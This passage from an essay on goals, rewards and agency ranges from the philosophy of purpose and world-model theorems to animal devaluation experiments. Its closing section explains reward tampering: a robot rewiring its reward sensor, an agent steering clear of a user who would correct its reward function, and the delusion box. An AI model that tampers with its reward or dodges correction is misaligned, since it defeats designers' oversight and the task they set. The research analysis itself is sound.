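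A goal input accounts for the case of the missing milk better than a torpedo's sensor does. The agent receives g = 4 and heads right whether or not cell 4 exists. The goal input can therefore direct behavior toward something that isn't there, as the idea of milk does for the person at the fridge. Unlike the agent, though, the person also expects to find milk and gives up after seeing the empty shelf.

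In a later exchange, Taylor explained purpose in terms of beliefs and desires, but he allowed beliefs to be tacit. Someone whose chair collapses believed it would hold, even if they had never thought about it. Allowing tacit beliefs is useful because people do many things on purpose without a vivid mental picture. But if tacit belief requires only acting as if something were true, then the table agent believes that stepping right leads to cell 4, and tacit belief no longer distinguishes it from the planner.

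Later philosophers refined the cybernetic account. Ernest Nagel's version, as Okasha (2022) describes it in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, requires plasticity and persistence. A system has plasticity if it can reach its goal from several starting points and by several paths, and persistence if it compensates for disturbances. The table agent has both, within the limits of a corridor. Nagel rejected the rival view that a goal requires a mental representation, because it can't cover cases such as a tadpole developing into a frog.

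Okasha agrees that a tadpole's growth is not much like deliberate pursuit, and he notes that researchers who study animal minds use "goal-directed" more narrowly, for behaviour that results from a mental representation of the goal. Parsons's definition of an end is closer to this narrower use. He was defining action, so he would have had no reason to count a tadpole's growth as an example.

### Does successful prediction settle the matter?

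The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we can treat a system as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and use them to predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. In his view, if the predictions are reliably good, the system really has those beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover inside it. Anyone who assumes that the table agent wants to be in cell 4 can predict every step it will take, so by this standard it wants to be there.

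This can seem too easy. Dennett himself considered crediting a lectern with a desire to stay where it is, which it always satisfies. He answered that the desire doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't already predict without it. This answer causes some trouble for the corridor agent, because the rule "step right if the goal's number is higher than the cell's" predicts it perfectly and is hardly longer than a statement of what it wants. In a large maze, crediting the agent with a desire would make its behavior much easier to predict. Whether the agent has a desire then depends on how complicated its surroundings are, even if a table controls it in both places.

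In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against this kind of view. He imagined a machine that holds a conversation by finding each reply in a vast list of every sensible conversation of a certain length. It would behave like an intelligent person, but Block thought it would have the intelligence of a toaster. A defender of Dennett can reply that nobody could ever build such a list, so anything that talks that well must be doing something cleverer. This is a good reason to infer prediction from flexible behaviour in practice, but it doesn't help with the corridor, where the table has only 20 entries and anyone could write it out.

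Okasha criticises Nagel for confusing what makes something goal-directed with how we can tell that it is. Dennett denies that the two differ. On Parsons's view they must differ, because an end belongs to the actor's point of view and not the observer's.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks at how a system learned instead of how well we can predict it. He defends the common practice of calling reinforcement learners agents but not systems trained by supervised learning, which uses examples of the right output. Both kinds of system learn to respond selectively to their inputs. But reinforcement learning is sensitive to whether an output is useful for what comes later, so it produces systems that exploit the effects of their outputs on their later inputs. For example, a chess program trained this way can give up a piece because of the positions that follow.

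This has an odd consequence for the corridor, where a system could acquire the 20 entries by trial and error or by copying a recorded expert, as in goal-conditioned imitation. The two tables would be identical, but on a natural reading of Butlin's account only the first would belong to an agent. Someone who thinks a thing's function depends on its history will accept this, since on that view a heart and a perfect accidental copy of it differ in the same way. However, neither table contains a prediction, so agency in this sense requires less than envisaging does. In other work, Butlin argues that systems which use a model to search ahead can do something more, which we can reasonably call acting for reasons.

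### The act as already finished

A few years before Parsons, the Austrian philosopher and sociologist Alfred Schutz gave a more detailed account of the actor's point of view in *The Phenomenology of the Social World* (1932). He held that before people act, they picture the act as something they have already done. The student thinks, in the future perfect tense, "by Friday I will have handed it in". Schutz called this picture the project. The actor then chooses the steps to carry it out, and can afterwards compare what happened with what they pictured.

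The project also determines where an act begins and ends. An observer who sees the student walk into the library can't tell whether the act is borrowing a book or writing a paper, because the walk looks the same either way and only the student's project determines which act it is.

A goal image functions as a project only if the agent connects it with what its own actions will bring about. Suppose a robot is given a photograph of a cup on a shelf as its goal. The photograph seems to fit Schutz's description well, because it shows the scene as it will look when the work is over. But the robot could simply match it to a photograph stored in a table and look up a movement, and any other label would then do just as well. The planners that work towards a goal image do make the connection, since they predict the result of each movement and compare it with the photograph.

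Schutz thought that Parsons had not taken the actor's point of view seriously enough. In 1940 he sent Parsons a long essay on *The Structure of Social Action*, and they argued about it by letter into the following year. Schutz complained that Parsons replaced what goes on in the actor's mind with an observer's scheme for interpreting it. Theorists apply the categories of means, ends and norms from outside, and the actor may not experience anything divided up that way. Parsons replied that nobody, including actors reflecting on themselves, can describe subjective experience without some conceptual scheme.

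The answer also matters for machines, though neither man was writing about them. The researchers who found plans inside the Sokoban network described its activity in their own terms, as routes and squares. If Schutz is right, such a description can't establish that the network has a point of view. On Parsons's view, descriptions of a person's end have the same limitation, so it would be unfair to hold it against a network. His position at least lets us investigate whether an agent predicts the goal state as a result of its own actions, and whether it acts because of that prediction. The table agent fails even this test, which is weaker than Schutz wanted because it doesn't address experience.

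### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The table works only because the corridor is so simple. Perhaps an agent that could achieve a wide range of complicated goals would have to predict what its actions do. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, at least two actions, fixed transition probabilities and no reward. The agent can see which state it is in, and every state can be reached from every other.

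A simple goal in their theorem specifies a set of states, or of state-action pairs, and whether the agent must be in one of them now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be combined in a sequence, where the agent must achieve each one before moving on to the next, or as alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of stages in its longest sequence.

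The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal ψ up to depth n, its policy π must satisfy

Pr(ψ | π) ≥ (1 − δ) max Pr(ψ | π′)

where the maximum is over all possible policies π′, and δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. If the best possible policy achieves a goal 80 per cent of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent has to achieve it at least 60 per cent of the time. This is the regret condition. (Regret is the usual term for how far an agent falls short of the best it could have done.)

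From the choices of such an agent, an observer can work out the probability p that action a leads from state s to state s′. Suppose the corridor's floor is slippery, so that a step right from cell 2 reaches cell 3 only 70 per cent of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. The observer doesn't know this. The agent starts in cell 1, and the observer gives it a choice of two tasks:

- Step right now. Then step right from cell 2 on ten occasions, and reach cell 3 on at most k of them.
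- Step left now. Then step right from cell 2 on ten occasions, and reach cell 3 on more than k of them.

The agent can always return to cell 2 for another attempt, so the first step does not affect its later chances. It only reveals which task the agent has chosen. The number of successes in ten attempts follows a binomial distribution, which gives the following chances for the best possible agent.

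| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | First step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Left |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Left |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Right |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Right |

As the observer raises k from 0, the agent switches from left to right at k = 7. This is the median number of successes, so the observer estimates p as 7/10. A less competent agent may switch slightly too early or too late. With δ = 0.5, it may choose a task only if that task's chance of success is at least half that of the better one, so it has to switch at 6, 7 or 8.

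In general, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Each attempt adds two stages to the goal, since the agent has to get to cell 2 and step right, and then has to end up in the correct place. Ten attempts plus the first step give a depth of 21. For δ = 0.5, the error bound is about 0.20 at depth 21 and about 0.06 at depth 201. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as it could (δ = 0.9) gives an estimate within 0.05 of the true value at depth 2,001. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, roughly as δ/√n plus 1/n.

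By repeating this for every state, action and next state, the observer obtains a complete set of transition probabilities, which is a world model. The estimates can be poor for rare events. If p is 0.001, δ is 0.5 and the depth is 201, the error bound is more than four times p, so the agent may have learned nothing about that event.

Richens and colleagues also prove that, by contrast, the choices of an agent that looks only one step ahead put no limit on any single transition probability, even if the agent is perfect. Such an agent has to be in one of a given set of states immediately after its first action, and it chooses the action that makes this most likely. Suppose that in cell 2 it steps right when told to be in cell 3 next. The observer learns that stepping right is at least as likely to work as stepping left, but both actions might work 90 per cent of the time, or both 1 per cent.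 If every action had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of p from 0 to 1.

### What the theorem shows about anticipation

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent trained to generalise to long tasks must learn a world model, and that "model-free" methods therefore do not avoid the need to learn one. This is right if learning a world model means acquiring the information in one. They add that the theorem establishes that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense.

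The proof needs only about as many goals as there are attempts, so someone could write a larger lookup table that covers the ten-attempt tasks and lists the best action for each. That person would have to know about the slippery floor. An observer could then recover the 70 per cent from the table, but the agent would still look up actions one at a time and would have no more expectation of reaching cell 3 than before. Much the same was true of the Q-learning agent, whose numbers let an observer with a map work out where the reward was.

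The table's size does become a serious obstacle if the agent has to handle every goal. The corridor's five cells and two actions make ten pairs, which form 1,024 sets. With three possible times, there are 3,072 simple goals and more than nine million sequences of two. Any selection of these sequences can be a list of alternatives, so there are over 2 to the power of nine million ways to write a goal of depth 2. Many are equivalent, but a real agent that could handle every goal must be working out its actions somehow rather than looking them up in a table. Prediction is therefore a plausible explanation of what it does, although the theorem doesn't require that explanation.

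Depth is also different from distance in time. "Eventually be in cell 4" has a depth of 1 even if cell 4 is a thousand steps away, and at that depth the bound is trivial. The result for short-sighted agents covers only goals for the next step. So neither result shows what an agent must know to pursue a single distant state, which is the clearest case of an end in Parsons's sense.

Another gap is that the observer recovers the real probabilities rather than the agent's view of them, and can do so only because the agent is competent in the real world. An agent with a detailed but false model would have a richer view of its future than the table agent, yet it might fail the regret condition. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover the agent's own model, false or not, if the agent does well enough by that model's standards. But this assumes that the agent has a model,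 which is what we wanted to find out.

Their experiments have a similar limitation. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret condition. The procedure still worked, and with goals of depth 50 the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. This is good evidence that the method tolerates uneven ability. However, every agent had an explicit world model and planned with it, so the experiments recovered something the designers had built in.

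*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. With δ at one half, the agent could choose between the two tasks by tossing a coin, and one could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for agents that don't act at random.

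Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't see everything applies even if all the states look alike, so that the agent can never tell where it is. After the first action, the best such an agent can do in these tasks is to move at random, since it has unlimited time and will eventually reach the right state. It only has to decide which task to choose, which requires the probability p. Cifuentes points out that the agent can therefore achieve a goal without knowing that it has done so. An observer could extract a world model from this agent, but it would be hard to describe the agent as having a future state in view. He suggests stating goals in terms of what the agent observes, and notes that an agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world. He adds that the result might also fail if the agent had to hurry.

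Other critics doubt that any real agent meets the regret condition. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if an imperfect agent chooses actions using only its current state and goal, then for any δ below 1 it does worse than the condition allows on some sufficiently deep goal. The paper proposes testing one transition at a time, using goals whose highest achievable chance of success depends on that transition alone. For example, an agent that handles web pages might model the login step perfectly and the rest of the site hardly at all.

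For a transition that passes, the error is at most about 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. Unlike the original bound, this one doesn't shrink to zero for an unreliable agent as goals get deeper. The tester must also already know the true probability, so the test can check an agent's knowledge but can't reveal anything new about the world. Still, people's knowledge is closer to this piecemeal kind. The student can foresee handing in the paper without being able to predict much about how the university works.

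### Whose goal is it?

An agent that predicts the goal state and acts on the prediction may still be pursuing a goal that somebody else supplied. Parsons's student didn't choose the subject of the paper either, but could have dropped the course or handed in nothing. A standard goal-conditioned agent that is given g = 4 can't reject the goal and can only choose how to reach it.

Some agents set their own goals. In *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018) train a second network to propose them. After each round of practice, a program checks how often the agent achieved each goal. Goals with a success rate between 10 and 90 per cent count as suitably difficult, and the second network learns to propose more like them. When a simulated four-legged robot practised in a U-shaped maze, the proposed goals gradually moved from the start of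 the maze towards the far end.

Colas and colleagues describe another method, which uses learning progress. In a simple version, the progress on a goal is the change in the agent's success rate:

LP(g) = |recent success rate − earlier success rate|

The agent then practises each goal in proportion to its progress on that goal. It also picks some goals at random, in case it has started to improve at one it had stopped practising. A robot with four possible goals might divide its time as follows.

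| Goal | Earlier success | Recent success | Progress | Share of practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a block to a mark | 30% | 50% | 20 points | 80% |
| Stack two blocks | 5% | 10% | 5 points | 20% |
| Touch the table | 99% | 99% | 0 | 0 |
| Have the sun rise tomorrow | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |

This robot ignores the sunrise, along with anything else it has mastered or can't affect.

Learning progress is a single number that the agent tries to increase. Choosing what to practise is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, with progress as the reward and a formula that the agent can't change. A defender of reward is right that a scalar still drives the agent's choice of goals, but progress doesn't replace the goal. Progress explains why the robot has its current goal, but while the robot is pushing the block, its movements depend on the goal's description of where the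 block should go. Two goals with the same progress lead to quite different movements.

Requiring an agent to choose its own rule for selecting goals, before any goal counts as its own, leads to an infinite regress, because the agent would need a further rule to choose that one. No person has chosen all of their own standards either. Parsons asks only for ends that are neither random nor a mere product of conditions, but the available methods tend to produce one or the other. Some choose goals at random. Those based on difficulty and learning progress fit goals to the agent's abilities, which are largely conditions. None of these methods selects a goal because of anything about the goal state itself.

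Once the robot can push the block to the mark every time, its progress falls to zero and it moves on, although the block is no less worth moving than before. People also lose interest in some ends once they achieve them, such as solving a puzzle. But someone who has learned to light a fire keeps lighting fires because they want the room to be warm.

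## In animals and people, does reward depend on goals?

Someone who lights a fire because they want a warm room should stop when a heat wave makes warmth unwelcome. They already know what a fire does, so they don't need to light one in the heat to learn that they would dislike it. Someone who lights a fire every evening out of habit may well light one anyway. Psychologists use the same reasoning in a procedure called outcome devaluation, which tests whether animals act for the sake of a result.

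### Making the food unwanted

An animal first learns an action that produces food, such as pressing a lever. The experimenter then makes the food unwanted, for instance by making the animal ill after it eats some. In the last stage, which psychologists call an extinction test, the animal can press the lever again but gets no food. The experimenter withholds the food because the animal could otherwise taste it, dislike it and learn on the spot to press less, even if it had never known what pressing would bring.

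Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind for free. They then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats averse to the earned food pressed less than the others in an extinction test, when the lever no longer produced food. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

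A single stored value wouldn't produce this effect. Suppose a Q-learning rat has a value of 0.9 for pressing the lever. It becomes ill after eating, not after pressing, so that value doesn't change. The rat should therefore press as eagerly as one with an aversion to the free food. If another rat has separately learned that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are worth 0.9, then lowering the value of pellets also lowers the value of pressing. A planner would behave this way, and so would an agent with a successor representation, which multiplies predicted outcomes by their current weights. The test is therefore good evidence that a rat represents the outcome, but weaker evidence that it works out the steps that lead to it.

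Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, give two criteria for goal-directed action. The action must reflect knowledge of what it causes, and the animal must want the outcome at the moment of choice. Devaluation tests the second criterion by changing what the animal wants. To test the first, an experimenter can make the food equally available whether or not the animal presses the lever. A goal-directed animal then presses less, though it wants the food just as much. These criteria come close to Parsons's requirement that an end figure in the actor's own view, but they concern what controls the action rather than what the animal experiences.

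Animals also learn facts about outcomes that have no value to them at the time. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan describe, thirsty rats with no shortage of salt pressed a lever for either water or a salty solution. When the experimenters later deprived them of salt, the rats that had earned the salty solution pressed more, although the lever now produced nothing. A record of how well the drink had satisfied their thirst wouldn't have led them to do this.

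### When habits take over

Rats sometimes fail the devaluation test. According to *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014), rats that keep practising long after learning the task continue to press for food they no longer want. The same can happen without long practice if food becomes available only after varying delays, which weakens the connection between each press and its reward. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit, and many explain it as model-free learning.

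This effect of practice has been hard to find in people. In one experiment, Tricomi and colleagues had people press keys for two snacks and then eat one of them until they were sick of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing. Three later studies did not replicate the difference. In two of them, most people kept responding for the unwanted snack after either amount of training, and the researchers concluded that the task creates habits within a day.

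Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspect that many of these people still wanted the snack, since they could save what they earned during the test and eat it later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, both worth money. Of their 107 students, 55 trained for one day and 52 for three. The researchers then told the students in a message that gold would now reduce their earnings.

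This time most people adjusted. A statistical analysis divided the students into 71 who responded strongly to the change and 36 who responded less, though most of the 36 still pressed somewhat less for gold. Longer training made people more responsive. Of the 52 who trained longer, 40 responded strongly, compared with 31 of the 55 who trained for a day. Before the test, the students had rated how pleasant they found each picture. Those whose ratings of gold and diamonds differed less also changed their behaviour less, with a correlation of 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found similar correlations, of 0.20 and 0.28, when they reanalysed data from two of the snack studies.

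These correlations are modest, and the researchers hadn't planned the analyses in advance. They had also predicted one group of students, not two. But they are right that stopping is good evidence that the outcome was guiding the action, while an animal or person who keeps pressing may have a habit or may still want the outcome. Continued wanting doesn't explain why the overtrained rats kept pressing, because if the food had merely remained attractive, rats with less training should have kept pressing too.

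### The reward paradox

Devaluation experiments suggest that animals represent an outcome separately from its value, but they don't show where the value comes from. In a video game, a program calculates the score and can pass it directly to a learning agent. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, point out that nothing in nature does this for an animal. It has to work out whether eating an apple was good from observations such as the apple's taste, smell and colour. They call this the reward paradox, because reinforcement learning treats reward as coming from the environment.

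One answer is to count hunger and thirst as part of the environment, as they would be under Sutton and Barto's boundary, so that the reward for eating an apple can depend on them. Juechems and Summerfield accept that this works for hunger but find it less convincing for a committed vegetarian offered a hamburger, because moral attitudes seem to belong to the person rather than to the person's surroundings.

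Their alternative begins with a desired state, or setpoint. Let θₜ be the animal's internal state at time t, such as its levels of food and water, and let θ* be the levels it needs. The distance between them is

δₜ = ‖θₜ − θ*‖

and the reward is the amount by which that distance shrinks:

Rₜ₊₁ = δₜ − δₜ₊₁

Suppose an animal is short of 4 units of water and 3 units of food. Its straight-line distance from its setpoint is √(4² + 3²) = 5 units. The table shows what one more unit of water or food is worth to the animal in this state and after it has drunk enough.

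| Missing water | Missing food | Distance | Reward for a unit of water | Reward for a unit of food |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 − 4.24 = 0.76 | 5 − 4.47 = 0.53 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 − 3.16 = −0.16 | 3 − 2 = 1 |

The same drink is rewarding when an animal is thirsty and slightly unpleasant once it has drunk enough, and nobody has to write a separate reward for each case. This change is easy to miss in a typical laboratory experiment because the researcher ends the session when the monkey is no longer thirsty enough to work for water. Until then, the reward is proportional to the amount the monkey drinks.

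The formula resembles the shaping rewards that designers add to help an agent learn, but it has no discount factor inside it, so it does affect which policy is best. If we add up the discounted rewards over an endless run, most of the terms combine and leave

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … = δ₀ − (1 − γ)[δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + …]

The starting distance δ₀ is fixed, so an animal gets the highest return by keeping its later distances as small as possible. It couldn't increase its return by making itself thirsty to enjoy a drink. But an animal pursuing the reward would therefore behave exactly like one trying directly to stay near its setpoint.

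Juechems and Summerfield want to extend the idea from bodily needs to ambitions. They imagine a school student choosing a career. She can't compare the rewards of every possible future, but she can decide to become a lawyer and then judge studying, exams and evenings with friends by whether they bring her closer to that goal. Even money sometimes has a setpoint. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more by staying out.

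Some behaviour does not fit the theory. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Psychologists largely abandoned drive reduction, an earlier version of the theory, because of such findings. Juechems and Summerfield concede that some behaviour depends on liking alone, such as taking another bite of dessert when already full.

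### Rewards made by instruction

If a goal can determine what counts as a reward, changing someone's goal should change how they respond to the same things. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, tested this in two studies of 30 people each. Participants rated consumer products and then saw them in sets of four. In some blocks they had to pick the product they liked best, and in others the one they liked least.

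Frömer and colleagues found that people chose faster when the products on offer fitted their current goal better, while the products' overall appeal had almost no separate effect. Earlier studies had found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive, which looked like an effect of reward. Frömer and colleagues found the same when people picked the best product, but when people picked the worst, they became slower as the options became more attractive. The estimated effect of fit on decision time was −0.37 in one study and −0.38 in the other, compared with 0.05 and −0.01 for appeal. A follow-up study in which participants received one of the products gave similar results.

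The second study scanned the brains of its 30 participants. In regions that researchers associate with value, activity depended on how much better the chosen product fitted the goal than the others did, but not detectably on how much more the person liked it. So the goal changed how people compared the products. However, the same regions also responded to the overall appeal of the four products, whatever the instruction.

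A more direct test of reward than how quickly people choose is whether they can learn from an outcome that has value only because someone has called it a goal. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, used unfamiliar abstract images, which people had no chance to associate with food or money before learning that they were goals. According to the published version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, such images could replace ordinary rewards in learning and produced reward-like signals in brain circuits that use dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward.

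People learn less efficiently this way, though. Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, think this is because people have to keep the goal in working memory while learning. In their experiments, students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct press earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract images labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct press produced the goal image.

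In an experiment with 54 students, blocks used from one to four different image pairs. Students learned best from points. Their accuracy was about 6 or 7 percentage points lower with a single pair of images, and it fell further with each additional pair. They still recognised the goal images about equally well in every block, so they hadn't forgotten which image they wanted.

More images might also have been more confusing. To rule this out, Molinaro and Collins gave another 51 students the same number of goal images in every block, but varied how easy the images were to summarise. The images were simple figures that differed in shape, colour and whether they were filled in. In the easy blocks, one feature was enough to identify the goals. For example, every filled figure might be a goal. In the hard blocks, students had to combine all three features. Accuracy was about 8 percentage points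 higher in the easy blocks.

Molinaro and Collins conclude that people gradually replace a set of goals with a simple rule for recognising success, which they call a compressed reward function. At first, this process resembles the program that trains a robot arm by comparing an object's position with its goal g. Once the rule is in long-term memory, a student can treat a filled figure as good without thinking about the goal. In another of their experiments, where the goal images stayed the same, students eventually learned about as efficiently from goals as from points, and they came to prefer images that had initially meant nothing to them. How people arrive at such rules is still unknown. Students who recognised success faster also learned better, but the better learning could have caused the faster recognition.

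Goals can even lead people to prefer an option that earns fewer points. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, examined data from 800 people who had learned to choose within pairs of symbols. In one pair, the worse symbol gave 10 points a quarter of the time and the better one gave 10 points three quarters of the time. In another pair, the better symbol gave 1 point three quarters of the time. People later had to choose between the worse symbol from the first pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better symbol from the second, worth 0.75. They picked the more valuable symbol only 42 per cent of the time.

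The proposed explanation is that people reward themselves for choosing the best option available. The reward they learn from is

ω × goal signal + (1 − ω) × points

where the goal signal is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and ω is the weight a person gives to it. To see how this works, we can count 10 points as 1 and 1 point as 0.1, and count a choice as a success whenever it pays the larger amount in its pair. With ω = 0.5, the symbol that pays 10 points has a learned value of 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.25. The one that pays 1 point has a value of 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.075, or about 0.41, so the person prefers it.

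People could also behave this way if they judged each payment relative to the highest and lowest in its group. The two theories differ when there are three options, paying for example 14, 50 and 86 points. The middle option should feel exactly halfway between the others on the relative theory, but counts as a failure along with the lowest on the goal theory. Molinaro and Collins ran a new experiment with these payments twice, and the goal theory fitted people's choices better both times. But the average weight on the goal signal among the 800 people was only 0.56, so the points themselves still mattered. Nobody could pursue the goal of choosing the best option here without caring about points.

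### Does the end come before the reward?

Evolution may have solved the reward paradox for bodily needs. Animals have inherited mechanisms that make food pleasant when they are hungry, and Juechems and Summerfield agree that the setpoints for hunger and thirst are probably innate. In their formula, the desired state still comes before the reward. But a setpoint for water isn't an end in Parsons's sense, because an animal, like a thermostat, can have a setpoint without any view of the state it regulates. A thirsty animal may have the water in view, but the formula doesn't explain how it comes to want water.

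In rats, how much an outcome is wanted seems to depend partly on having tasted it. Balleine and Dickinson let rats press for sugar solution in a single session and then made them ill. The rats pressed less in a later test only if they had tasted the sugar again in the meantime and found it unpleasant. Similarly, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues found in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that rats that were no longer very hungry kept pressing for food pellets unless they had previously eaten the pellets while at that level of hunger. In these cases, an earlier experience of reward determines how much the rat wants the outcome it represents.

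The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats did less of an action whose outcome had been paired with illness, even if they hadn't tasted that outcome again. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, offer an explanation. They trained rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar solution. After one bout of illness, the rats immediately did less of the second action, but they did less of the first only after tasting the sugar again. So an action close to the food can depend on an immediate reaction to it, while an earlier action depends more on what the rat has learned about the food's value.

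People can learn what an outcome is worth without experiencing it first. The students who read that gold would now cost them money mostly stopped pressing for it before losing any, and in McDougle and colleagues' experiment a label was enough to make an image worth learning from. This is good evidence that people can calculate a reward from a goal once they have adopted it. It is weaker evidence about why they adopt it, because the participants got their goals from an experimenter, and the students in Molinaro and Collins's 2026 experiments took part for course credit.

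The evidence therefore fits a cycle better than a fixed order. Past rewards help determine which outcomes an animal or person wants, and pursuing one of those outcomes then determines what counts as a reward. *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) similarly separates selecting a goal from pursuing it, and proposes that the brain values things differently in each phase. Dessert could matter a lot to someone deciding how to spend the evening, but hardly at all to someone already studying for an exam.

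Goals that serve no obvious need are the hardest to explain. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that the explanation is circular if people choose goals for their expected reward and the reward depends on the distance to a goal. A goal could instead be a means to another goal, as the exam is to law school, but such a chain has to end somewhere. They admit that they don't know how people set goals like climbing a mountain, and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. This is Parsons's utilitarian dilemma again, with innate setpoints on one side and arbitrary choices on the other. They also mention that people often take up goals suggested by friends or advertisements, but an advertisement is part of the situation, and many people who see it never want the product.

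## What happens when the reward and the end come apart?

A designer who wants a program to win at chess might reward it for capturing pieces as well as for winning. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto warn against this, because the program might find a way to take pieces even if it loses the game. Suppose a win earns 10, a loss earns nothing, and each capture earns the usual value of the piece, such as 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and 3 for a bishop. A program that takes one bishop and wins gets 13, while one that takes the queen and a rook and then loses gets 14.

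Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward only actual wins. Potential-based shaping would also work here, because when the game ended, it would subtract any reward the program had received for its lead in material.

In either case, the designer solves the problem by writing a better reward, but this isn't enough if the agent can alter the reward signal.

### A robot that can rewire its sensor

Suppose a robot has to keep a fire burning. A heat sensor sends it a reward of 1 on every step while the fire burns and 0 when the fire is out. The robot can also spend five steps rewiring the sensor so that it sends 10 on every step, whether or not the fire is burning. If the robot stops tending the fire to rewire the sensor, the fire goes out.

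With γ = 0.9, tending the fire forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Rewiring the sensor gives no reward for five steps and 10 per step after that, which is worth 0.9⁵ × 100, or about 59. A robot that maximises the reward it receives will therefore rewire the sensor, and would do so even if the job took 21 steps.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call this reward tampering in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, and some of their examples are real. Some versions of a Super Mario game have a bug that lets a player run any code by making particular moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In the 1950s, rats that could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains forgot to eat and sleep.

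One remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, is for the agent to judge the future by the reward function it has now. Let Θₜ be the reward function in place at step t, and let k be the present step. An ordinary agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

so it can gain by changing the later reward functions. Schmidhuber's agent maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

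It predicts which states will follow from its actions and scores them all with Θₖ, which it can no longer change. The table shows the result for the robot if its current objective gives 1 for each step the fire is lit.

| Plan | Total of the rewards received | Total by the present objective |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tend the fire | 10 | 10 |
| Rewire the sensor | 59 | 0 |

The second robot behaves much more like an actor with an end in Parsons's sense, because it can still fail, whereas the first robot can succeed by changing what counts as success.

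Keeping the present objective is a disadvantage when that objective is wrong. Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid world in which the designers want an agent to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its reward function initially gives more reward for rocks. A user will correct the function if the agent passes by, and the agent can also change the function itself. An ordinary agent changes it to reward both rocks and diamonds, and collects both. An agent that judges outcomes by its present function, and foresees that a corrected function would change its later actions, avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks.

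A third agent also judges by its present reward function but plans as if that function would control all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user or to tamper, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds. This result assumes, among other things, that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents could inspect the function, for example, the agent might benefit from changing it to seem more cooperative.

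### The delusion box

Scoring the future by a fixed objective works for the robot because the objective is about the fire. If the objective were a high sensor reading, the robot would still rewire the sensor. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) studies this problem with an imaginary device, the delusion box, which lets an agent replace its observations with anything it chooses.

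They first consider an agent whose reward is part of what it observes and lies between 0 and 1. With the box, the agent can give itself a reward of 1 forever. It may not be sure that the box exists, but if it expects an average reward of r̄ without the box, it will start using the box by the time its confidence that there is one exceeds

1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects an average of 0.5 therefore needs to be no more than 67 per cent sure.

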